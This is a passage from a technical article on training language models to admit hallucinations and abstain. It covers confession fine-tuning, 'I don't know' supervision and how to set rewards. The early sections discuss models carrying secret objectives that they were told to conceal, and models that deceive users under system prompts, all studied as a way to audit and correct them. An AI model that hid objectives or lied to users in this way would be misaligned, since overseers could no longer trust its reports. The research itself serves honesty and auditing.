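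$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

The original GPT-4.1 never confessed, so its recall and F1 were both 0. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.98 and made false confessions in at most 1% of control trials. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

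Training on 770 exchanges about school subjects generalized remarkably far, since the test tasks ran to between 20 and 150 turns. But to confess in these tests, the model also had to disobey an instruction to keep a secret. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often it followed a developer's instruction when a user's request conflicted with it, in cases unrelated to lying. Compliance fell from 72% to 61%. They think this contributed to the confessions but is unlikely to be the main cause.

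Transfer also depended on the wording of the question. Asking whether the model had a secret objective gave an F1 of at least 0.96. Asking whether its behaviour was harmful gave 0.32 with one wording and 0.55 with another. Some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful, which explains part of the drop. Even so, a model with one general honesty trait should be less sensitive to wording than this.

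### Why training needs some dishonesty to correct

Honesty data should only have an effect where the model would otherwise be dishonest. Training a model to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France won't make it more honest, because it already says that.

The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning supports this. As in pretraining, the loss on the right token is $-\log \hat p$. The model computes the probability $\hat p$ from a raw score $z$ for each token, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the right token's score is

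$$\frac{\partial(-\log \hat p)}{\partial z} = -(1-\hat p) .$$

The lower the probability $\hat p$ that the model already assigns to the honest reply, the harder a training example pushes the model toward that reply. The push is 0.01 when $\hat p$ is 0.99 and 0.28, or 28 times as strong, when $\hat p$ is 0.72.

Those two values are accuracies from SRFT, so they only roughly approximate probabilities. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 could already tell a true answer from a false one in the follow-up turn 99% of the time. When they trained it to give false answers half the time, but not to admit them, this fell to 72%. So in full SRFT, the wrong answers seem to create some dishonesty, which the admissions then correct.

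Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method. They kept the wrong answers in the dialogues but trained the model only on the admissions. Detection of secret objectives fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. Some of the transfer returned when they added an instruction to give a false answer in the dialogues that contained one. Training the model to say false things explains most of the effect, but not all of it, since detection held up better on the other two tasks.

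The car-repair data from Wang and colleagues meets the same condition with less work. Its system prompts already push a model into deceiving users, so the admissions have deception to correct, and nobody has to train the model to deceive first.

General honesty training applies to some hallucinations but not others. If a model gives 3 July as someone's birthday despite an internal signal that it doesn't know the date, honesty training has a mismatch to correct. There is no such mismatch when the model is sincerely mistaken, because its answer agrees with what the model represents as true.

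For one experiment, Li and colleagues picked questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. When the admissions in the training data followed the answer key, the model learned to call its own firm belief false, and transfer mostly disappeared. When the admissions followed the model's belief instead, it learned to call its mistaken answer true and the correct answer false, and much of the transfer returned.

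Models therefore seem to generalize the habit of reporting their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Retracting confident errors still requires an answer key, because there is little reason to expect general honesty training to teach a model which of its beliefs are wrong.

### An earlier warning about what spreads

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied transfer in reward models, which judge other models' responses rather than write their own. They trained these models to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on other kinds of task, using 69 pairs of training and test sets.

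At first, the results seemed to reflect one general trait. A version of LLaMA-30B (an early open model from Meta) trained on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

The researchers then built test sets in which the response that follows the instruction differs from the one that sounds more like ordinary text. Models trained on general instructions preferred a disobedient response if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and they favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions. Across all the tests, LLaMA-30B chose the right response 66% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more probable as text. Larger models did better on the ordinary tests, but on average no better on those designed to expose such failures.

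These models are old, and a model that judges responses poorly may still write good ones. Even so, a model can pass a wide range of tests without having learned the intended trait if another trait leads to the same responses. In the tests that Li and colleagues used, honesty and disobedience both led to a confession. A test of admitted hallucinations has the same problem if every answer in it is false, because a model that takes back everything gets full marks.

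### Own errors and supplied errors

The original SRFT is a poor fit for hallucination because it trains the model to state false things as fact. A natural fix is to use wrong answers the model already gives instead of supplying them. In a spring 2026 project, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested whether this keeps the benefits without the damage.

They asked GPT-4.1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro ten times each and kept those it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They built two training sets from these questions. One used *supplied errors*, which were wrong options the model never chose in its ten attempts, and the other used its *own errors*, which were wrong answers it had given. The dialogues and training settings were otherwise alike, which makes this a clean comparison. They also trained versions that answered in free form without seeing the options.

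| Result for GPT-4.1 | Trained on supplied errors | Trained on own errors | No SRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 gets right | 48% | 11% | 9% or about 0% |
| Admissions after wrong answers minus admissions after right ones, under orders to conceal | 48 points | 5 points | about 5 points |
| Takes back a wrong answer it wouldn't give itself | 89% | 89% | – |
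| Takes back a wrong answer of its own | 27% | 47% | – |

Supplied errors did far more damage to the model's answers. Afterwards, the model got almost half of the SimpleQA questions wrong, though the researchers had used only questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly. They also tested the original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* and found a similar error rate of 43%. Li and colleagues had seen no significant loss on three hard benchmarks once they prompted the model to reason step by step, and they inferred that the false answers hadn't spread far. But the false answers evidently did spread to SimpleQA's short factual questions, which look much more like the training data.

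It is less certain how much training on a model's own errors raises its error rate, because Chaurasia and colleagues report GPT-4.1's rate without SRFT as 9% in one place and essentially 0% in another. They may have counted different things. The rate is zero by definition for the answers used to select the questions, but a fresh set of answers could well contain some errors. Training on own errors raises the rate by two percentage points if the starting rate is 9%, or by eleven if it is zero.

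Despite the damage, training on supplied errors transferred much better than training on the model's own errors. With no special instructions, every model readily admitted that a wrong answer was wrong, including the one without SRFT. When told to defend the answer, the model without SRFT stopped admitting errors, but both trained models still did. When told to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, only the model trained on supplied errors still distinguished right answers from wrong ones in its confessions. It also scored nearly perfectly on confessing secret objectives, while the model trained on its own errors scored much lower.

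These results can seem to contradict *Spilling the Beans* because the two papers use "on-policy" differently. Li and colleagues apply it to any wrong answer that the model learns to produce or gives when instructed to, so their supplied errors count as on-policy once the model has trained on them. Chaurasia and colleagues reserve it for errors that the model makes unprompted, and call the original recipe off-policy. Both papers find good transfer from supplied errors that the model learns to state itself.

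It isn't clear why training a model to admit its own errors transfers so poorly. One possible reason is that the model believes its mistakes, so admitting them isn't really honest. Chaurasia and colleagues compared mistakes that the model gave in 13% of attempts on average with mistakes that it gave in 65%. Transfer was nearly the same for both, and well below that of supplied errors. They tentatively suggest that transfer depends on reports that match what the model believes. That fits the experiment with Humanity's Last Exam but is hard to reconcile with their own result. A model that gives an answer only 13% of the time presumably doesn't believe it, so training it to admit those mistakes should have transferred better.

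A simpler explanation may be that the transfer requires some dishonesty to correct. Training on the model's own errors left its factual answers almost intact, so it probably created little new dishonesty for the admissions to correct. Training on supplied errors taught the model to say things it knew to be false. If this explanation is right, the damage to factual answers and the transfer have the same cause, and a better choice of wrong answers won't separate them. Chaurasia and colleagues did not test this. A trainer could check it by measuring, for each kind of error, how much training on the wrong answers alone reduces the accuracy of later admissions.

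For hallucination, the last two rows of the table matter more than the transfer to secret objectives. Each version took back 89% of the wrong answers that the model would never have given. When the wrong answer was the model's own, the version trained on own errors took it back 47% of the time and the other version 27%. So the training that transferred less to secret objectives was better at getting the model to take back its own errors, which is the goal when training it to admit hallucinations. Its lead could partly reflect a greater readiness to take back any answer of its own, including correct ones, which this test didn't measure. We also can't say whether 27% is an improvement on GPT-4.1 without SRFT, because the researchers couldn't reliably classify that model's replies.

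These results all come from one model, mostly with a single random seed, and the experiments on causes are small, but the difference between 48% and 11% is large enough to take seriously. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that SRFT with supplied errors is suitable for auditing but not for a model that people will use. An auditor can keep a trained copy separately and question it about the original model's transcripts. Li and colleagues report that detection of secret objectives falls only from 0.98 to 0.90 with this method. It is much less promising for catching hallucinations, because the copy takes back only a quarter of its own wrong answers.

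### How other training removes abstention

Even if honesty training made a model admit ignorance, later training could undo it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect. They trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Only correct answers earned a reward, although an instruction with every problem allowed the models to answer "I don't know".

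They then gave the models questions that have no answer, such as maths problems with a key fact removed. Every model said "I don't know" less often than it had before ordinary training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 30% to 8%. The starting rates were all low, so the training removed most of an already weak habit.

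Training directly on unsolvable problems brought back the habit of saying "I don't know". Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rewrite some of the training problems to make them unsolvable, and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on these and 0 for any other reply. These problems replaced 10% of the training data. The table shows the results on SelfAware, a set of factual questions without known answers ("where are all aliens located?"), and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

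| Model | "I don't know" on SelfAware, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable maths | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model hardly learned to abstain on maths at this ratio and needed about 30% unanswerable problems. Larger shares did more harm to accuracy on solvable maths. With half of the problems unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

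This result appears to strongly support transfer, since the training included no factual questions. But the tests can't establish that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, as Shi and colleagues conclude, because all the answerable questions were about maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question, including what the capital of France is, would score 100% on SelfAware. An unanswerable question also differs from one that a particular model can't answer. No one can solve the problem with the missing fact, and a model can notice the gap just by reading carefully. The question about Kalai's birthday has an answer, so to abstain, DeepSeek-V3 would have to detect that it never learned the date.

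The study does establish that ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce abstention when nothing in the training rewards it, which matters for the order of training. Wang and colleagues applied their honesty training as a separate final phase, so their results don't show whether the gains in honesty would last if the model were later trained on maths problems.

### An experiment on hallucinations themselves

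These studies don't directly show whether honesty about other things leads a model to admit hallucinations. Li and colleagues and Chaurasia and colleagues mostly tested the reverse, whether admitting factual errors leads a model to admit secret objectives. Shi and colleagues began with unanswerable maths problems.

Wang and colleagues came closest, but they studied lies, and their definition of a lie excludes genuine errors. But it includes false statements that a model makes in momentary confusion about something it knows, so picking Einstein over Fermi when it knows the facts would count. A guess at a birthday the model doesn't know would probably never have entered their tests. In two of the settings, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 75% of the time when nothing pushed it to lie. Hallucinations are most common on questions where the model's success rate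 is low.

A suitable experiment would start with one model and a few thousand factual questions, with success rates estimated by sampling. The trainer would then make three copies and train each on the same amount of data:

- *General honesty.* The model confesses deceptive instructions, broken rules or secret objectives. The data contains no factual quizzes and no "I don't know".
- *Direct admission.* The model abstains on questions it can't answer and takes back its own wrong answers.
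- *Unrelated data*, to show what further training does by itself.

The original model would be a fourth point of comparison. It has to be dishonest on a fair share of the general honesty examples, or the training will have nothing to correct. The first copy also has to lie less in new settings after training, since a failure to admit hallucinations would mean little if the honesty training hadn't worked.

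All four models would then answer new questions. For abstention, the trainer would compare how often each one says "I don't know" at low and high success rates. For after-the-fact admission, the trainer would take the share of wrong answers that a model takes back and subtract the share of right answers it takes back. The subtraction matters because a model can also take back many right answers. In one of their settings, Wang and colleagues found that a model acknowledged 77% of its wrong maths solutions as wrong but said the same of 40% of its correct ones.

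Each copy will make somewhat different mistakes, so it would help to question all of them about one fixed set of answers from the original model as well. The test doesn't have to be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the admission rate from 27% to 37%, at the usual 5% significance level, the trainer needs about

$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.27 \times 0.73 + 0.37 \times 0.63)}{0.10^2} \approx 340$$

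wrong answers per model, and more if the false admissions are to count too.

Grouping the wrong answers by how consistently the original model repeats them would also be useful. General honesty training is more likely to help with answers that change between attempts than with mistakes the model repeats every time.

Until someone shows that general honesty training is enough, training models directly to admit hallucinations looks like the safer plan. GPT-4.1 already admitted nearly all wrong answers it hadn't written itself when nothing pushed it to conceal them, so unwillingness to admit error isn't the main obstacle. The trained versions took back 89% of wrong answers they hadn't written but less than half of their own, which suggests that recognising the error is harder. General honesty training mostly changes what a model is willing to say, but to abstain on the right questions, the model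 also has to be trained to match what it says to what it knows.

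## Supervised training on "I don't know" answers

The most direct way to make a model's answers reflect its knowledge is to fine-tune it using its own record of right and wrong answers. The trainer first estimates the model's success rate on each of a few thousand factual questions. The training target is the correct answer for questions the model usually gets right and "I don't know" for those it usually gets wrong. The trainer then fine-tunes the model as usual, computing the loss only on the reply.

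With a cut-off of 0.5, three training records could look like this:

| Question | Correct in ten attempts | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded Science of Mind? | 10 | Ernest Holmes |
| Which dwarf is a chief character in "Lord of the Rings"? | 3 | I don't know |
| Where is Benedict located? | 0 | I don't know |

The counts come from two different models, so this isn't a real training set. The correct answer to the second question is Gimli, and a trainer who set the cut-off at 0.1 would use "Gimli" as the target. The correct answer to the third question is Hubbard County, which the model never gave.

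### Why unfamiliar facts teach guessing

The third record could give the answer "Hubbard County" instead of "I don't know", which seems more useful because it would teach the model something. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on unknown facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts with varied prompts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each trained model on other questions.

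The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions was usually highest, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they substantially reduced accuracy. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model reliably got right.

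A simple linear formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning the known half adds 3.65 points and learning the unknown half takes away 4.15. Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller effects, on kinds of question that the training data didn't include.

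Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what replies to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Under cross-entropy loss, its best blind guess is to match how often each target appears in the unfamiliar examples. The model therefore learns to produce a place name if those targets are place names, and "I don't know" if they all read "I don't know".

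To check this, they trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. The version trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The version trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more instead. The third version had just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. A trainer therefore can't skip the sampling and add "I don't know" to random questions.

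A second cause may be that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues that found this effect. A model that had just learned "Hubbard County" as the location of one place might then give it as the location of others.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained a model on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to it, after changing the answers in that half to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the original answers, it had answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct ones fell from 43% to about 36%. Training for 50 passes over the data no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

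### From R-Tuning to Llama 3

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the recipe, asked the model each question once, then trained it on the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model had answered correctly. Because every example included the correct answer, the "unsure" ones still taught facts the model didn't know. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the trained models ranked right answers above wrong ones, and the results were uneven. LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On factual questions from new domains, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6, below the 78.1 from ordinary fine-tuning.

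In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) replaced the whole answer with an apology for being unable to give one. They asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and used the apology as the training target if all ten replies were wrong. Another version turned each question into ten training examples, one per reply, keeping the right replies and replacing the wrong ones with the apology.

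| Training | Abstains on questions it can't answer | Abstains on questions it used to get right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers only | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Apology if all ten replies were wrong | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Ten records per question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Yang and colleagues think that the ten records help the model learn its limits in finer detail. But the two methods also have different cut-offs for abstaining. If a question's success rate is $p$, a share $1-p$ of its ten records contains the apology. A model that learns these proportions and always gives its most probable reply will abstain when $1-p > p$, or $p < 0.5$. The other method abstains only when $p < 0.1$. The higher cut-off alone could explain why the model abstained more on both kinds of question.

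Training only on correct answers looks harmless in this table, but it reduced accuracy to 87.7% on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly. This drop fits the finding about unfamiliar facts, since the model could hardly have known the answers to about a quarter of the training questions.

Meta used a more cautious version for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls it *knowledge probing*:

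1. Llama 3 writes a factual question about a snippet of text.
2. It answers the question several times without the snippet.
3. It grades each answer for correctness against the snippet, and for how informative it is.
4. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, it writes a refusal, which becomes the training target.

This method needs no human-written questions. It doesn't train the model to refuse questions it sometimes gets right, so it should cause less over-refusal than a method that labels each question from a single answer.

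### ConfQA

*ConfQA* (2025), also from Meta, applies the same method to Llama-3.1-70B with only 3,000 questions. A script generates the questions from DBPedia, a public database of facts, each about one attribute of a person, place or thing. They are split evenly among popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects. The model answers under a prompt that includes the words "Answer only if you are confident". If a larger model judges the answer correct, the database's answer becomes the training target. Otherwise the target is "I am unsure about the answer". The researchers then fine-tune the model for one pass over the data, with the prompt included in every example.

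They chose simple facts because longer answers are built from them, and hoped that the caution would carry over to those answers. The table compares the original model without the prompt to the fine-tuned model with it. The last column applies the formulas from Yona and colleagues' simulation to the same proportional cut in wrong answers.

| Test set | Wrong, before → after | Correct, before → after | Fall in correct answers | Fall predicted by the simulation |
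|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 26.0% → 5.2% | 52.0% → 31.5% | 39% | 54% |
| IMDb (films) | 21.0% → 4.2% | 44.8% → 32.5% | 27% | 54% |
| CRAG (mixed questions) | 25.7% → 4.4% | 58.7% → 39.4% | 33% | 59% |
| SimpleQA | 35.9% → 2.1% | 20.0% → 4.9% | 76% | 81% |

The paper's main claim is that hallucinations fall from 20–40% to under 5%, which is accurate except on DBPedia, where the rate was 5.2%. But the model also lost between a quarter and three quarters of its correct answers. The loss came close to the simulation's pessimistic prediction on SimpleQA, which covers obscure details, and the model abstained on 93% of the questions in that dataset.

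The improvement depends heavily on the prompt. Before fine-tuning, adding the prompt left wrong answers on DBPedia at 26%. After fine-tuning, the model gave 17.5% wrong answers without the prompt and 5.2% with it. Training seems to have made the model follow an instruction it previously ignored. This lets a developer switch strict abstention on and off with one sentence, but without that sentence, the model hallucinates on CRAG almost as often as before fine-tuning (23.4% against 25.7%).

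Another experiment trained on the same 3,000 questions, always with the correct answer as the target. Without the prompt, abstentions on DBPedia fell from 22% to 1.5% and wrong answers rose from 26% to about 50%, while correct answers fell slightly. Gekhman and colleagues had found that training on facts a model didn't know was almost harmless if it stopped early, but they measured accuracy in a model that answered every question. Llama already abstained on some questions, and one pass through the data removed most of those abstentions, so stopping early may preserve a model's knowledge but not its tendency to abstain.

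A system that can search the web can recover many of the lost answers. When Meta's researchers ran a search only if the fine-tuned model was unsure, the system answered 77.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 78.1% when it searched every time. On CRAG, searching only when the model was unsure cut the median response time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds.

### Training the model to check its answer first

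All of these methods train the model to abstain without first examining an answer. VeriFY, the method from Altinisik and colleagues, trains it to write a draft and check it before replying. Most of the training text comes from the model itself:

1. The model answers the question. Asked who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, it says Eisenhower.
2. A larger model writes a verification question, such as which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared.
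3. The model answers that question without seeing its first answer, and says Truman.
4. It answers the original question again with the verification question and answer in view. It says Truman again.
5. A judge model compares the first and last answers. If they agree, the record ends with the answer. Here they don't, so it ends with an admission that the model doesn't know enough.

Truman is correct, so in this example the model abstains even though it found the right answer. The rule only detects disagreement, and when the model is in use there is no answer key to show which answer is right.

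Loss masking leaves the wrong answers in the training text but excludes them from the loss, so the model can learn how to respond to "Eisenhower" without learning to say it. Self-report fine-tuning, by contrast, trained GPT-4.1 to produce its wrong answers, and those answers spread. The researchers also discard every record in which a wrong first answer passes the check. The model therefore never practises abstaining on mistakes it repeats consistently, so the method is unlikely to help with sincere mistakes.

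With only the wrong answers masked, VeriFY withheld right answers on 5–8% of TriviaQA questions across eight models. Knowledge probing did so on 9–22%. That comparison flatters VeriFY, because it also left more wrong answers in every model, and any method can avoid over-refusal by abstaining less. A fairer comparison uses whichever version of VeriFY left about as many wrong answers as knowledge probing did:

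| Model | Knowledge probing: wrong | Knowledge probing: right answers withheld | VeriFY: wrong | VeriFY: right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.2% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.9% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 14.1% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

So checking first avoids roughly a fifth to two fifths of the over-refusal. This may overstate the benefit, because the comparison labels each question using one sampled answer, while the Llama 3 method requires the model to fail consistently.

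The difference was larger on questions unlike the training data. After knowledge probing, Gemma-2-9B withheld 58% of the answers it could have got right on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts. After VeriFY, it withheld 19%. However, 56% of the answers it gave after VeriFY were correct, compared with 65% after knowledge probing. A model trained with VeriFY also has to write out the whole check before every reply, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

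### Choosing the cut-off, the examples and the wording

The cut-off should depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *ConfQA* compares its rule with a stricter one, which keeps an answer as the target only if the model is right at least four times out of five. Under that stricter rule, wrong answers on DBPedia fell to 1.5%, but correct ones fell to 17%. On SimpleQA the model abstained 99% of the time. If the cut-off is too high, the trained model abstains on questions that the original model gets right six or seven times out of ten. If it is too low, the trained model keeps giving wrong answers to questions the original almost never got right.

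Dropping the questions that a model only sometimes answers correctly doesn't solve this. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model on facts that PaLM always got right and another on facts that PaLM got right only with some prompts. The second model was more accurate overall (43.6% against 40.5%), mainly because it did better on other facts that PaLM only sometimes got right.

The share of abstention examples affects how often the model abstains. In the experiment where half of the targets were "I don't know", the model abstained on 41% of test questions, reasonably close to the roughly 36% of facts in that dataset that were unknown to it. To check the share, a trainer can plot the abstention rate against the original model's success rate. The curve should fall steeply as success rises. If it is nearly flat, the model has learned how often to abstain but not on which questions. If it is high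 everywhere, the training data probably contains too many abstentions.

The kind of training question matters as well. When Meta's researchers took their 3,000 training questions from MMLU, the model got only 8% of DBPedia questions right with the prompt, compared with 31.5% after training on DBPedia. Llama-3.1-70B scores about 83% on MMLU, so "I am unsure" was probably a minority of the training targets. The researchers suspect that MMLU's mixture of facts and skills lowered the model's confidence overall.

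The prompt's wording has to be the same in training and in use. A model trained without the "confident" prompt but tested with it gave 13.8% wrong answers on DBPedia, compared with 5.2% for the model trained with it. Trainers can check for this by running the test with the prompt, without it, and with a paraphrase. They should also read some of the abstentions, because Yang and colleagues found a few replies in which "I don't know" was followed by the correct answer.

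*Mixing in ordinary data* is meant to preserve the model's other abilities, but it may be unnecessary with a small training set. ConfQA's MMLU score stayed at 83% without mixing, and Yang and colleagues found almost no loss of helpfulness on general requests. When Meta's researchers added 10,000 general examples to their 3,000, correct answers on DBPedia with the prompt fell from 31.5% to 20.7%. Without the prompt, wrong answers rose from 17.5% to 23.2%, close to the original 26%.

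The researchers blame the facts in the added data, although most of it was instruction-following exercises. Another possibility is that the added examples lacked the prompt, so the model learned to abstain only when the prompt was there. Either way, a bad mixture shows up as a widening gap between results with and without the prompt, while too little ordinary data would show up as lower scores on unrelated tasks. Trainers who mix in other data should first remove examples that state facts the model doesn't know.

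### When the labels no longer fit the model

Labels become outdated when the model forgets facts as well as when it learns them. If the model forgets who founded Science of Mind, a training example with the answer "Ernest Holmes" will train it to guess.

Abstention training also makes the labels harder to update. After training, the model replies "I don't know" to many questions, so sampling it again measures its tendency to abstain as well as its knowledge. The trainer can relabel with a prompt that requires an answer, or sample a copy saved before the abstention training if little else has changed.

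None of these studies tracked labels as they became outdated, but Altinisik and colleagues ran a useful substitute test by training models on each other's records. Gemma-2-9B abstained on about 16% of TriviaQA questions when trained on its own records, but on only 1.5% when trained on Qwen2.5-7B's. They suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently, so a model doesn't learn from another family's records when to abstain.

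That can't be the whole explanation, because records also failed to transfer within a family. Gemma-2-2B abstained on at least a quarter of questions after training on its own records, but on only 4% after training on those of the larger Gemma-2-9B. The larger model, trained on the smaller one's records, abstained on 17% of questions, with only a small loss of precision. This is probably because the larger model knows more, so training on its records teaches the smaller one to answer questions it doesn't know the answers to. If so, old labels should be most dangerous after a model has lost knowledge, for instance when a developer reuses them for a smaller version.

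After any substantial change to the model, it's worth sampling answers to a few hundred of the old questions again and counting how many labels change. Some will change by chance, so the trainer also needs to know how many change between two rounds of sampling from the same model. If the first count is clearly higher, the dataset needs new labels. Reinforcement learning avoids this work because it scores the model's current answers.

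## Setting the reward for "I don't know"

For reinforcement learning, the trainer has to choose a *ternary reward*, which gives one score for correct answers, one for abstaining and one for wrong answers. These scores determine how high the model's chance of being right must be before answering earns more than abstaining, and some scores reward guessing on every question.

### Deriving the threshold

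Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns $a$ and a wrong answer earns $-w$. If the model's success rate on a question is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-w) = p(1+w) - w .$$

Abstaining earns $a$ whatever $p$ is, so it pays better when $a > p(1+w) - w$, or

$$p < \frac{a+w}{1+w} .$$

The right-hand side is the *abstention threshold*. Right-or-wrong grading sets both $a$ and $w$ to 0, which puts the threshold at 0. No success rate is below 0, so abstaining never earns a higher expected reward than answering. Giving $-1$ to everything except a correct answer sets $a = -1$ and $w = 1$, which also puts the threshold at 0.

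The values 1, 0 and $-1$ put the threshold at 0.5. For any other threshold $t$, the trainer can leave $a$ at 0 and set the penalty to $w = t/(1-t)$, since

$$\frac{w}{1+w} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{1/(1-t)} = t .$$

This is the penalty behind the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 0.67.) Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests their later version of the rule, in which abstaining earns $t$ points and a wrong answer earns nothing. That gives the same threshold on a different scale:

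| Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

The three rows with a threshold of 0.75 give the model the same incentive. For example, multiplying the rewards 1, 0 and −3 by a quarter and adding 0.75 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Anyone comparing papers should therefore convert their rewards to thresholds first, because an abstention reward of 0 can go with any threshold, depending on the other two rewards.

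### What each avoided error costs

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.95 on 400 questions, 0.6 on another 300 and 0.1 on a final 300. It knows these rates and always chooses between answering and saying "I don't know" according to which has the higher expected reward. The last three columns give each policy's score, which is the number of correct answers minus the penalty times the number of wrong ones.

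| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 590 | 410 | 0 | 590 | 180 | −640 |
| Best for penalty 1 | 560 | 140 | 300 | 560 | 420 | 140 |
| Best for penalty 3 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 380 | 360 | 320 |

A penalty of 1 makes the model say "I don't know" to the questions it nearly always gets wrong. This avoids 270 errors and loses 30 correct answers, or one correct answer for every nine errors avoided. Raising the penalty to 3 makes the model say "I don't know" to the middle group as well, which avoids another 120 errors but loses another 180 correct answers, or 1.5 correct answers for every error avoided.

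A model that abstains on questions with success rate $p$ gives up $p/(1-p)$ correct answers for each error it avoids. The condition $p < w/(1+w)$ is the same as $p/(1-p) < w$, so the penalty $w$ is the most correct answers the trainer is willing to give up to avoid one error.

Any penalty between 1.5 and 19 leads to the same 600 abstentions, and any penalty above 19 makes the model abstain on all 1,000 questions. A trainer who raised the penalty from 3 to 10 and saw no change might reasonably try 20, and would lose the remaining 400 answers.

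Real models can estimate their success rates only roughly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each copy had a different penalty for wrong answers, and abstaining always earned 0. The last column shows the number of correct answers lost per error avoided, compared with the row above.

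| Penalty | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.48% | 11.44% | 0.08% | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.61% | 6.25% | 6.13% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.78% | 6.05% | 8.16% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.81% | 5.23% | 12.96% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 7.6 |

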